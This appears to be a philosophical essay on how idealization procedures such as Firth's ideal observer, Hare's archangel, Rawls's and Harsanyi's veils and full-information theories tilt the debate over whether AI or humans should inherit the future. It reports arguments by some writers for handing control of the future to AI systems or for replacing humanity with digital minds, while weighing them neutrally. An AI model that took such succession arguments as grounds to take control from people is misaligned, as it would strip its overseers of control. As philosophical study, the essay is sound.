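# How the choice of idealization procedure prejudges whether humans or AI should inherit the future

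## What an idealization procedure is and what it is asked to decide

An idealization procedure is a specified way of improving a deliberator, or a group of deliberators, and then treating the verdict they would reach as authoritative or as evidence. The improvement might be more information, less bias, greater consistency or more time to think. Moral philosophers, including Adam Smith and David Hume, have used versions of this idea for centuries to explain what makes something right or good. Writers now also use it in a newer debate about succession, or whether AI systems should take humanity's place, either as those who steer the future or as those whose lives give it value. They often ask what people would conclude if they knew more, cared more widely or had longer to reflect, and the answer depends heavily on which of these improvements the writer chooses.

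### One question, two panels

Suppose a government convenes two panels and asks both whether most of the universe's resources should go to digital minds, which run on computer hardware and have experiences that matter morally. Both panels must assume that such minds can exist. This assumption is respectable because most of the experts who answered the survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, though their support was tentative. Both panels also learn that digital minds cost less to sustain than humans, multiply faster and are easier to keep happy.

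The convenors require the first panel to be fully impartial, so its members may give no extra weight to their own families, nations or species. Members of the second panel keep all their existing attachments and get a much fuller briefing on how digital minds work, what their lives feel like and how many of them a single star could power.

An outsider could guess the outcome from these instructions alone. Suppose the resources behind one human life could support a thousand equally good digital lives. Members of the first panel cannot favour the human for being human, so if they also think that more good lives make a better world, they will choose the digital minds. *Eigenism* (2026), a work on ethics for a shared human and AI future, sets out the same reasoning in order to resist it: if digital minds need fewer resources and are easier to keep contented, utilitarianism, the view that one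 should produce as much welfare as possible, points toward humanity replacing itself.

The ratio of a thousand to one will influence the second panel much less. A mother on that panel can learn that a family of strangers would be happier in her house than her own children are, and still have no desire to make the exchange. Her preference never depended on believing that her children were the happiest possible occupants, so the briefing doesn't correct a mistake. If enough members feel the same way about humanity and its descendants, the panel will keep most of the resources for humans, and further briefings on the inner lives of digital minds will change little.

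Neither forecast holds under all assumptions. The LessWrong post *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* uses the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time will probably last longer, to argue that a wholly impartial judge would side with humanity. According to the post, humanity comes from a process of improvement that began in the primordial soup, whereas an AI that destroyed humanity would have improved itself for only a short while and so would be more likely to stagnate or perish. The rule is crude, and many long-lived species have died out. But the post does show that the first panel has to assume that a digital civilization would endure.

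The second panel's forecast also has a gap, because a person who loves her town and her grandchildren may have no use for a galaxy a billion light years away. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) suggests a deal in which current human values govern the nearby region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Both panels might answer yes to that deal. They would disagree only if the second panel's attachments extend to those distant regions, for instance because its members care about humanity's long-run place in the universe.

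So a forecast of this kind is always conditional on certain assumptions, under which a certain design pushes the verdict a certain way. A tilt is a push that one can predict from the design of a procedure before anyone runs it.

### Who steers and who matters

The term "succession" covers two changes that can happen separately. In control succession, AI systems rather than humans make the decisions that shape the future, though humans may still exist and live well. In experiential succession, digital minds rather than humans are the beings whose experiences give the future its value. A benevolent AI governing ten billion contented humans would be control succession alone. A human government that filled the galaxies with happy digital minds, and kept governing them while its own population dwindled to a handful of officials, would come close to experiential succession alone. The panels' question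 is mainly about the experiential kind. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) makes a similar distinction between "successionism", which accepts the disappearance of humans, and "handoverism", in which humans survive while an AI directs their civilization.

Control succession comes in degrees. At the mild end, societies rebuild some of their institutions around AI, for example because it is harder to corrupt than officials, and people still review the large decisions. At the far end, humans no longer make choices or judgments even about their own lives. Some of the public quarrel of November 2026 came from failing to distinguish the two. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's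 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that carries out a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, rejects the denial as inconsistent with Amodei's earlier writing and with what other leaders at the company have said.

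Others favour control succession openly. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to make nearly all high-stakes decisions once they have proved aligned, coherent and good at moral philosophy. The essayist Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, reject the idea, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Williams adds that the general public dislikes it intensely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, grants that handover is a bad solution but complains that the companies disowning it have nothing better to offer, short of not building superintelligence.

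Fewer people defend experiential succession, and those who would accept a world without humans do not always cite experience as their reason. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, likens AIs to children. Asked about AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, according to an essay relayed in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that Daniel Faggella, who campaigns for a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, opposes human torment and destruction but remains open to a future that belongs to digital species. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) points out that even many people who look forward to a posthuman future reject AI heirs, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, perhaps as minds uploaded to computers. An uploaded human is a digital mind by the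 definition above, yet the second panel might well regard one as family.

The arguments for the two kinds of succession also differ. The argument for control succession is that AIs would make better decisions, while experiential succession is defended on the grounds that digital minds would have better lives or could be far more numerous. A wise panel could therefore endorse one without the other. It might hand decisions to an AI in the belief that the AI would look after humans, or keep decisions in human hands and use them to fill space with digital minds.

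### Why anyone idealizes

We consult imaginary panels because actual opinion can be unreliable, and on succession it is rather unreliable. People don't know facts that matter, such as which machines, if any, can feel. Someone who devotes years to the happiness of a robot dog that feels nothing is making a mistake by their own standards, and so is someone who mistreats a machine that does feel. People are also biased. Those who know the technology best tend to have money and reputations at stake, and they accuse one another of acting on those interests. Castro reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

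Resignation is a subtler distortion. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people hold this view because it seems inevitable to them, whether or not they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). If he is right, they are substituting a forecast for a value judgment. Haste is another distortion. Teslo found people in San Francisco who expect AI systems to begin improving themselves without human help within months, which would leave little time to settle a matter that may bind everyone who comes later.

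The natural remedy is to ask what people would think without these faults. People already use small versions of this remedy, as when a judge steps down from a friend's case or a buyer waits a day before making an expensive purchase. The result of a full-scale idealization can serve in two quite different roles.

An idealized verdict can serve as evidence about whether humans or AI should inherit the future. This use assumes that the question has a correct answer independent of what anyone thinks, and that better deliberators are more likely to find it. Alternatively, the verdict can be what makes an answer correct. To say that a future full of digital minds is good then just means that a suitably improved judge would approve of it or want it, and there is no further fact for the judge to get wrong.

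Bentham's Bulldog relies on both. The essay argues that if moral facts exist, reflective AIs are more likely than humans to discover them, and their conclusions are evidence. If no moral facts exist, the AIs should act like a parliament of the theories that humans would hold after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, half of these idealized humans accept the total view (the best outcome has the largest sum of welfare), 30 per cent accept a person-affecting view (an outcome is better only if it is better for someone), and 20 per cent think that an extra happy life improves the world only above some threshold of welfare. In this second case, the result of reflection is itself the standard, because there are no moral facts to discover.

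If the procedure favours one side, the significance of that depends on whether its verdict is evidence of the correct answer or is what makes the answer correct. Suppose the verdict is evidence and the impartial panel leans toward digital minds. Taking away its members' attachments may have removed a distortion, or it may have left them unable to perceive something real, like colour-blind judges at a painting competition. One can at least argue about which is likelier. If the verdict is what makes the answer correct, there is no accuracy to argue about, and defenders of the procedure need another reason for choosing it over its competitors.

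### The settings of a procedure

Whatever its use, a procedure needs a number of design decisions. The table gives seven, together with the choices that the two panels embody.

| Setting | What the designer decides | Impartial panel | Attached panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Which facts the deliberator has | A short briefing | A full briefing |
| Exclusions | Which motives it must set aside | All partiality | None |
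| Consistency | How well its judgments must fit together | Not stated | Not stated |
| Empathy | Whom it feels for | Nobody more than anybody else | Those its members already love |
| Time | How long it deliberates | Not stated | Not stated |
| Extrapolation base | Whose attitudes go in | Humans | Humans |
| Combination | How separate verdicts become one | Not stated | Not stated |

Nobody could run either panel without filling in the blanks, and an apparently minor choice, such as requiring unanimity instead of a majority vote, might reverse the outcome. As the sixth row shows, both panels consist entirely of humans and consult no digital minds, a choice that is easy to make without noticing.

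Philosophers and AI researchers have named several idealizations that differ in these settings. An ideal observer is a hypothetical fully informed and impartial judge whose reactions determine what is right or good. Roderick Firth, who gave the theory its modern form in 1952, required the observer to know all the nonmoral facts, imagine them vividly, and be disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. He left out moral facts because an observer defined as knowing what is right could hardly explain what rightness is. Since there is only one judge, there are no verdicts to combine. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. It relies almost entirely on consistency and starts from whatever the person already believes.

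The long reflection is a proposed period, perhaps a very long one, in which a secure civilization works out its values before it does anything irreversible. It idealizes those values mainly by allowing more time. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together. CEV therefore idealizes in several ways at once, and its extrapolation base, the group whose wishes are extrapolated, is humanity.

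### Three ways to prejudge

The charge that a procedure prejudges whether humans or AI should inherit the future may mean that the procedure affects the verdict, that it does so predictably, or that it does so without justification.

A procedure affects the verdict if some other procedure, applied to the same people, would have produced a different answer. Saying that it does is hardly a criticism, since a method of improving judgment would be useless if it could never change a judgment. Establishing an effect requires comparing outcomes, or at least having good reason to expect them to differ. The effect may not consistently favour either side. For example, a long deliberation might end in favour of humans or of AI depending on who happened to speak first.

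An idealization procedure is tilted toward a verdict if we can predict from its design, together with assumptions about the facts, that it will favor that verdict. The tilt can be strong or weak, since a design may make a verdict nearly certain or only somewhat more likely. A tilt is not necessarily a flaw. A court that refuses to hear confessions extracted by torture will predictably convict fewer defendants, but this doesn't make the rule a bad one. Likewise, if digital minds can suffer, telling a panel so will predictably make the panel kinder to them, and it would be odd to call the panel rigged for that reason.

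Lack of justification is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove. A critic must show that a setting favours one side and that its designer has no good reason for it that doesn't already assume the verdict. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts a 2015 quarrel in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk cheerfully admitted to being pro-human. A procedure would strongly favour Page if it required deliberators to set aside prejudice in favour of their own species, and would favour Musk just as strongly if it accepted loyalty to one's own kind as a legitimate value. Whether either tilt is unjustified depends on whether preferring humans is more like racism or more like a parent's love, and people who disagree about succession tend to disagree about that too.

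## More information

Page and Musk disagreed about whether loyalty to one's own species is a prejudice, but neither would probably object to a better-informed panel. More information seems to be the one improvement that gives no side an advantage, though it hurts people whose position depends on a falsehood. This is roughly right if the deliberators need only a good briefing, but much less certain if they have to know everything.

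### What full information requires

Philosophers developed the requirement as part of a theory of what is good for a person. The simplest such theory is that something is good for you if you desire it, but it fails because people can desire things by mistake. Someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water wants to drink something that will poison her. Full-information theories instead base what is good for her on what she would want if she knew the facts. Richard Brandt, who set out a version in 1979, counted a desire as rational if the person would still have it after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as she can and at a suitable moment.

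Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism* and a companion paper, gives a slightly different account, on which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation "from a standpoint fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. The wording is indirect because a fully informed self has different needs. In a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She has reason to look up the times, but her informed self already knows them and has no reason to. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That joy hardly shows that the labourer should spend his evenings on mathematics. The informed self therefore has to act as an adviser and say what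 it wants for the person it used to be.

These theories are about one person's life, but succession concerns everyone's, and what a woman wants for distant galaxies may have little to do with her own good. Applied to succession, the requirement concerns what she would want the future to contain, or would advise her actual self to support, if she knew and vividly grasped all the relevant facts. In Railton's version, she would know whether any machine feels anything. In Brandt's, she would have only the information available to the person, roughly the science of the day, and would have to work with probabilities because the science of 2026 has not settled the question.

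The case for adding information does not depend on which verdict one hopes for. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, and they can do all this without knowing which flavour will win. They only want her to find out what each one is really like. (The philosopher David Enoch doubts that people who think idealized desires create value are entitled to this reasoning.)

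### Facts about machine minds

In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the robot-dog case, the owner, Alfred, mistakes the machine for a living puppy. If he knew that it felt nothing, he would stop caring about it in the way he does now. He would also be horrified to learn that a warehouse robot he had left jammed against a wall had been in distress all weekend. His values would be the same in both cases.

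More information can also change which future a panel favors. If the proposed digital heirs feel nothing, a panel that cares about experience will see no value in a galaxy full of them. If they are mostly happy, the same panel has a reason to create a great many. If they mostly suffer, it has a stronger reason to prevent them than if they felt nothing. Control succession depends on other facts, mainly whether an AI would govern competently and honestly, which a machine with no inner life might do.

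Nobody yet knows the facts about experience, and the nearest substitute is expert opinion. The 67 respondents to the survey in *Futures with Digital Minds*, conducted in February and March 2025, gave a median probability of 90 per cent that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent that someone will eventually create one. They put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 4.5 per cent, by 2030 at 20 per cent, by 2040 at 40 per cent, by 2050 at 50 per cent and by 2100 at 65 per cent. The questions covered only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, which excluded simpler machines that could feel a little.

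The respondents also expected numbers to grow quickly. Asked to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, they gave median estimates of one year for digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a thousand humans, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion. Some expected this to take centuries, or never to happen. Whether those lives would be good was another matter. Opinion leaned slightly toward yes, without any consensus. Optimists mentioned deliberate design for well-being and the ability of digital minds to modify themselves, while pessimists mentioned neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. A panel briefed by these experts would therefore hear that the stakes may soon be enormous and that nobody is sure whether they are enormously good or enormously bad. (How likely consciousness must be before replacement looks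 better in expectation depends on how the panel counts welfare.)

The organizers recruited people who had thought about digital minds, and such people probably find them more plausible than most people do. Median estimates for 2040 were about 50 per cent among researchers on digital minds and among AI research and policy experts, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. However, a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers also found even odds, for 2050. Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026.

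In a minor finding, the survey's experts broadly expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can suffer or flourish. If they are right, accurate information would make ordinary people more inclined to give such minds a share of the future. But it would make people like Alfred, who attribute feelings to machines that have none, less inclined to give those machines a share. The experts expected only a minority of unfeeling systems to claim persistently that they had feelings, but in a vast population of systems, even a small fraction could convince many people like Alfred.

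A fully informed person also knows her own motives. Carlsmith's Betty is passionate about a cause, but would give it up if she realized she had adopted it to impress a friend. Similarly, some enthusiasts for digital heirs might discover that they were echoing their colleagues, and some defenders of humanity might discover that they mostly feared losing status. It is hard to guess which side would lose more supporters.

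### What the facts leave open

Two sisters could both know everything there is to know about digital minds and still disagree about whether the inhabitants of the future should be human. The elder thinks it matters in itself that they be human, and no further information would change her mind. The younger sees nothing special about being human.

This is unsurprising on a view that goes back to Hume, which holds that knowledge helps people reach the ends they have, but no amount of it implies that they should have those ends rather than others. Carlsmith adds that if someone's present, imperfect knowledge can't settle what to want for its own sake, perfect knowledge won't help either.

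Brandt's procedure might still change the elder sister's preference. If it began with childhood films about murderous robots, repeated and vivid acquaintance with gentle robots could remove it. But the preference may have no such origin, in which case the procedure would have nothing to correct. A robot that cares only about making paperclips will keep making them however much it learns. The two sisters have far more in common with each other than with that robot, so human deliberators may well agree more than Hume's view guarantees, though nobody has shown that they would agree on whether humans or AI should inherit the future.

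If there were moral facts and the briefing included them, the sisters could read in it whether being human matters in itself. But whoever wrote that part of the briefing would have decided the question before the panel met. Firth excluded moral facts from his ideal observer's knowledge for a related reason.

A briefing that leaves out the moral facts can still be biased, because someone has to decide which other facts are relevant. A panel could be told only true things but hear a great deal about the happiness of digital minds and very little about what humans would lose. The obvious safeguard is to give the panel all the facts.

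### One mind and every life

It may be impossible for anyone to be fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable, and Connie Rosati attacked it on similar grounds a year later. In Shemmer's summary of their shared objection, a fully informed person would have to know how events feel to people who lead very different lives, and she could only know this by experiencing the events as they do. To compare the experiences, she would have to occupy all of these points of view at once, but some of them exclude each other.

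Human and digital lives could provide an extreme example. A shepherd might be content partly because he has never wanted to be anywhere else, while a digital mind might think a thousand times faster and share memories with its copies. A judge who remembers being the digital mind cannot feel the shepherd's contentment as he feels it, and one who has forgotten cannot compare the two lives.

Sobel considers letting the judge live each life in turn, with amnesia after each and all the memories restored at the end. The amnesia keeps earlier lives from affecting how the judge experiences later ones. But suddenly remembering the shepherd's life, along with a million others, may be nothing like living it, and the judge might go mad. The order of learning may also matter. A judge who spends the first thousand years among human families could form attachments that affect how they respond to everything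 afterwards, and one who starts among digital minds could form different attachments. Carlsmith suspects that such differences could persist even if both judges eventually learn the same things.

One can vary the order, as the ice-cream testers do, but if the results differ, someone has to combine them. The post by crazy88 favours a parliament of many versions of the same person, each developed along a different path, who vote and trade. No member has to live every life, so no member can compare them all, and the outcome may depend on how many seats go to versions who have lived as digital minds.

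A bolder reply is that judges can assess a life without living it. Most people can tell, without going to prison, that a year there is worse than a year at home. This seems right for ordinary comparisons, and a theory can still be acceptable if it leaves a few others unsettled. But the comparison between human and digital lives is far from ordinary, so the reply may not extend to it.

If the judge does have to live the lives, some of them may convert her. Carlsmith imagines machines that produce bliss, and people who come to regard time in them as the highest good because their brains receive such a strong reward signal. Even if you knew that you would agree with them after trying the machines, you couldn't tell from that alone whether you would have discovered how good such experiences are or simply become an addict who approves of the addiction.

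Digital minds make this problem acute because their designers might be able to increase the reward they feel. A judge who must feel what the happiest digital mind feels could come away wanting to fill the universe with that feeling. She would also have to live as a parent, which changes what people value too, but engineered bliss might sway her more than anything evolution produced. Much of this bias toward digital minds comes from the demand that she grasp the facts vividly, which is also where Railton's requirement begins to overlap with a demand for feeling.

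### A judge the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith argues that a version of himself with full information would need something like a galaxy-sized brain. He imagines this being, "galaxy Joe," showing him its ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal beyond saying that the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a dreadful mistake, and Carlsmith doesn't know whether to believe it.

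The example also raises a problem about succession. No human brain could store a record of every possible life, let alone compare them. A mind that could would need a far larger memory than ours, would probably think much faster, and would not need a body or a family. It would resemble a vast digital mind more than it resembled the people who appointed it, so requiring full information may bias the choice between humans and AI toward AI.

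However, a judge that resembles the digital heirs would not necessarily favour them. A galaxy-sized brain could in principle consist of living tissue, so size alone does not make the judge a machine. Even if it is a machine, most of the proposed digital heirs would be closer in capacity to a human than to the judge. Sobel worries that an idealized self, used to far greater capacities, might see its original self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the original was better off dead. A judge with that attitude might think the same of any digital mind far less capable than itself. Galaxy Joe may not favour minds at all, since the world he wants is apparently not conscious, and neither humans nor happy digital minds would inherit it.

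Designers could also try to correct the attitude by telling the judge to assess each life by how it goes for the one who lives it, not by how far it falls short of the judge's own. Railton's adviser already has to consider the actual person's situation. But Shemmer points out that the theory gives the adviser no standard for turning its own desires into advice suitable for someone else. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting a person's good, which the theory was supposed to define. Without such a standard, a preference for digital heirs, or any other preference the judge acquired during idealization, could influence the advice.

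So a judge's likeness to a digital mind is only a weak reason to expect it to favor digital heirs. There is a stronger case that any verdict from such a judge would be hard to trust. If there is a correct answer about succession and the judge's opinion is evidence of it, we need some reason to think the judge is reliable. Chess players accept moves they can't explain from a computer because the computer wins, but nobody can score past decisions about who should inherit the universe, so a vast mind has no comparable record. If instead the judge's verdict is what makes an answer correct, its authority has to come from the judge's connection with the person it idealizes, and enlarging the judge weakens that connection. Few owners deciding whether to put down an old dog would defer to a galaxy-sized mind that had once been the dog. Rosati makes the related point that a person may "contend that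 the fully informed person [is] not really her", though she isn't sure how much this matters.

Shemmer describes a closely matching case, in which a person's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and would like the actual person to convert too. It would be unreasonable for the actual person to convert merely because her informed self wants her to. Shemmer proposes that advice is an imposition unless it can be justified, at least in principle, to someone she has good reason to trust. Galaxy Joe's advice about the mirrors would fail this test unless some intermediary could understand his reasons. An announcement, without reasons, that digital minds should replace humanity would also fail.

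A verdict in favour of humanity, announced without reasons, would be just as open to doubt. In practice, though, the doubt helps humans more, because they are already in control and a government that sets aside a verdict it cannot check will usually leave things as they are.

It could instead appoint a judge with a more limited mind. Carlsmith says he would put more trust in a ghostly version of himself that had unlimited patience and could visit any place or time, but was not much cleverer than he is. This ghost could explain its decision in terms other people understood. But it could not take in everything, so somebody would have to choose where it went. A ghost that spent its time among contented digital minds might reach a different decision from one that watched the last human family leave Earth.

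## More impartiality

Both the ghost and whoever plans its journey may have favourites. The usual safeguard is impartiality, which forbids a judge to favour anyone, including himself, merely because of who they are. Philosophers have designed several kinds of impartial judge, which differ in what they must set aside. A judge who is allowed to care whether someone is human will often reach a different verdict on whether humans or AI should inherit the future from one who must set that aside.

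### An observer without favourites

Roderick Firth's ideal observer is impartial because he requires it to be disinterested and dispassionate. Rawls (1999) notes in *A Theory of Justice* that this observer lacks particular interests but keeps general interests, because without them it would have no significant moral reactions. For example, it may want children to be safe, but without favoring its own child.

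An interest in humanity could be general or particular. If "human" describes a kind of creature, with certain capacities and a way of living, the observer can care about humans as it cares about children. If the word means the descendants of one lineage on one planet, it works more like a surname, and the observer has to set that interest aside. Rawls complains that Firth doesn't specify the general interests, so nobody can work out what the observer would approve of. A designer could therefore give the observer an interest in happiness wherever it occurs, or in the survival of human ways of life, and call it disinterested either way.

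Firth also requires the observer to be otherwise normal. If this means resembling a normal human being, as is most natural to assume, the observer would presumably keep some ordinary human tastes, perhaps including a fondness for human faces and babies, and so would slightly favor human heirs. But in a future with a thousand digital minds for every human, a statistically normal individual would be a digital mind.

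Firth admitted that any plausible description of his observer would be "a partial description of God". In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe objects that such an observer is cut off from human sensibilities, so we can't tell how it would react or why its reactions should bind us. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, whom people imagine by drawing on long experience of judging others and being judged. Smith called this spectator "merely a man in general" and "the representative of mankind".

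A spectator of this kind can inherit the prejudices of the society that imagines him. Ben-Moshe observes that in a slaveholding society, giving equal attention to "all concerned" might mean giving it only to other slaveholders. He therefore adds a second stage, in which a universal spectator considers all the people the action affects. Supporters of digital heirs could reply that including only people repeats the slaveholders' mistake. Their opponents could reply that a representative of mankind is the right judge of what should become of mankind.

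### Hare's archangel

R. M. Hare's impartial judge, in his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*, is an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no moral weakness. Ordinary people have to act quickly and on poor information, so they mostly rely on the rough principles they grew up with. According to Thomas Nagel's review in the London Review of Books, Hare thought these principles need to be justified at another level, which he called critical thinking and which allows no appeal to moral intuitions. The archangel can do all its thinking at this level.

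Hare starts from the claim that moral judgments are universal. If I judge that I ought to do something to you, I must accept that someone ought to do the same to me if I were exactly in your position, with your preferences. To know what that position is like, I have to represent your preferences fully, and Hare held that in doing so I acquire equally strong preferences about what should happen to me if I were in your place. The archangel does this for everyone affected. It then has all their preferences itself and weighs them by strength, as a person weighs a wish for cake against a wish to be thin. The result is a form of utilitarianism that tries to satisfy preferences as far as possible.

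The archangel must give no special weight to its own preferences and must set aside every moral intuition, including the intuition that humans come first. Loyalty to humanity can still affect the verdict because some people have it, and the archangel counts what people want. Eight billion people who badly want the future to belong to human descendants would carry a great deal of weight against a few thousand digital minds who want it for themselves, but much less against the trillions of digital minds who might exist later. Hare was willing to consider possible people, which makes his archangel more favorable to a large digital population.

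Hare believed that all of this followed from the logic of moral words. If he was right, the archangel is only following logic, and it would be a mistake to call it biased against humanity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Hare says that he was disappointed not to have persuaded others, and that posterity is unlikely to accept the theory as logically valid. Without that support, the rule against appealing to intuitions about humanity is a choice that the designer has to defend like any other.

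### Choosing without knowing who you are

A veil of ignorance achieves impartiality in the opposite way, by removing knowledge. The choosers can be as selfish as they like, but they cannot arrange things to suit themselves because they don't know which person they will turn out to be.

The economist John Harsanyi used this idea in the 1950s to argue for utilitarianism. Rawls reconstructs the argument by imagining someone choosing which of several societies to join. At first the newcomer knows his own talents and can predict how he would fare in each. Then he loses this knowledge piece by piece, until he assumes only that he has an equal chance of being any member, with that member's preferences, abilities and social position. If a society has *n* members with welfare levels *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ, his expected welfare there is *u*₁/*n* + *u*₂/*n* + … + *u*ₙ/*n*, which is the average. So a newcomer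 with no aversion to risk will join the society with the highest average welfare.

Rawls's veil hides more than Harsanyi's. The parties behind it don't know their class, talents, idea of a good life, attitude to risk, generation, or how rich their society is. They do know general facts, such as the principles of economics and the laws of human psychology. Unlike Harsanyi, Rawls doesn't let them assume they have an equal chance of being anybody, because nothing they know supports that assumption. He argues that under such uncertainty they will protect themselves by choosing equal basic liberties for all and allowing economic inequalities only if these benefit the worst off.

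He also objects that Harsanyi's newcomer, who might be anyone, with anyone's aims, has no aims of his own by which to compare the possibilities. What another person's way of life is worth to us is different from what it is worth to him. This already makes it difficult to compare the lives of a monk and a racing driver, and it is worse if the newcomer might be a digital mind that wants only to solve equations. Such a mind's life might be superb by its own standards but hardly worth having by those of most humans.

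Rawls concedes that his veil of ignorance does not stop the parties from favouring their own generation. They know that they all live at the same time, so they can refuse to save anything for later generations. He fixes this by changing what they care about, and elsewhere he assumes that they want their decision to seem responsible to their descendants. But this protects future beings only if the parties regard them as descendants. Richard Sutton, who likens AIs to children, might count digital minds as descendants, but most parents probably would not. Rawls assumes that the parties are human, so his veil leaves this question open. A designer who wanted the parties to be impartial between humans and digital minds would have to hide from them which they were.

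### A sum or an average

Rawls found that two ways of being impartial lead to different versions of utilitarianism. The first is that of a perfectly sympathetic spectator, who imagines himself in each person's place in turn and feels a faint copy of their pleasures and pains. The strength of his approval corresponds to the pleasure left after subtracting the pain. Each additional happy person adds to his approval, so he prefers the society with the largest total happiness. The second is that of a selfish newcomer with an equal chance of being anyone in the society. He will live only one life, so extra people benefit him only if they raise the average.

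Rawls concludes that the total view is the ethic of "perfect altruists", while the average view suits a single rational individual trying to do well for himself. The two views agree when the population is fixed. If it can change, the total view favours growth whenever the population rises faster than average welfare falls. Digital minds that cost little to run could make the population rise very fast.

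Suppose there are two possible futures. Future H has 10 billion humans, each with a lifetime welfare of 10. Future D has no humans and 10,000 billion digital minds, each with a lifetime welfare of 8. A life with a welfare of 0 is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it.

| Who judges | Value of H | Value of D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spectator who adds up everyone's welfare | 100 billion | 80,000 billion | D |
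| Someone with an equal chance of being anyone who exists | 10 | 8 | H |
| Someone with an equal chance of being any of 10,000 billion possible beings | 0.01 | 8 | D |
| Living humans who know that they are human | 10 | 0 | H |

The judge in the third row might never exist. Only 10 billion of the 10,000 billion possible beings live in H, so she has a one in a thousand chance of living there. If non-existence counts as zero, her expected welfare is a thousandth of 10, or 0.01, in H and 8 in D, where she is certain to live. (This assumes that the same being could live as a human in H and as a digital mind in D. If no being could be both, there are 10,010 billion possible beings, and the figures change only slightly, to 0.00999 and 7.99.) Her expected welfare in each future is the total welfare divided by the same number of possible beings, so she will always agree with the spectator who adds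 up welfare.

She and the judge in the second row are both selfish, and neither knows who she will be. They reach opposite verdicts only because one of them is sure to exist. A designer could easily overlook that difference, or leave out the guarantee of existence because "imagine you might be anyone" sounds more generous without it.

Rawls would reject the third row. He says the choice behind his veil "is not a gathering of all actual or possible persons", because such an assembly would no longer be a natural guide to intuition. It is hard to know what someone who might never exist should want. Counting non-existence as zero treats it as equivalent to a neutral life, but a person who never exists can't receive a zero. However, restricting the veil to those who will exist is also a problem, because the choice between H and D determines who will exist.

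The second row has other weaknesses as a defence of humanity. Its judge favours H only because the humans happen to be happier. If the digital minds had a welfare of 12, which their designers might well be able to arrange, she would choose D. Because she ranks futures by average welfare, she would also reject a future in which the humans of H lived alongside the digital minds of D. The average there would be about 8.002, although no human would be worse off than in H and trillions of digital minds would have good lives.

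Rawls discusses one more device, based on an idea of Nagel's. A person chooses as if she were going to split into all the members of a society and live each of their lives separately. She takes no chance, since she will be everyone, but she also won't have a single stream of experience in which joys can make up for sorrows. Would you rather become 10 billion people at 10 or 10,000 billion at 8? Rawls thinks it is unclear what someone would choose in such a situation, but that maximizing the sum no longer seems the natural answer.

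In the fourth row, the judges are living humans who expect H to be their own future and D to remove them from it. They are the only plainly partial judges in the table, and they agree with one of the impartial judges.

### Experiments with the veil

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with 6,261 participants in total, on how a veil of ignorance affects people's judgments. One case was the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Some participants first considered a version in which they had an equal chance of being any of the six people. When they then judged the ordinary version, they approved of the push more often than participants who had not done this exercise.

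The exercise had similar effects on a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation, where it led more people to choose the more effective of two charities. The experimenters also tested other explanations and found that the effect did not come from anchoring (the pull of an earlier number or answer on a later one), thinking about probabilities or simply taking someone else's perspective.

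*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, a later study by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, asked people which policy for allocating ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic they would prefer if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. In samples of 414 and 1,276 people, the question shifted preferences toward saving younger patients, and older participants went from opposing this to supporting it.

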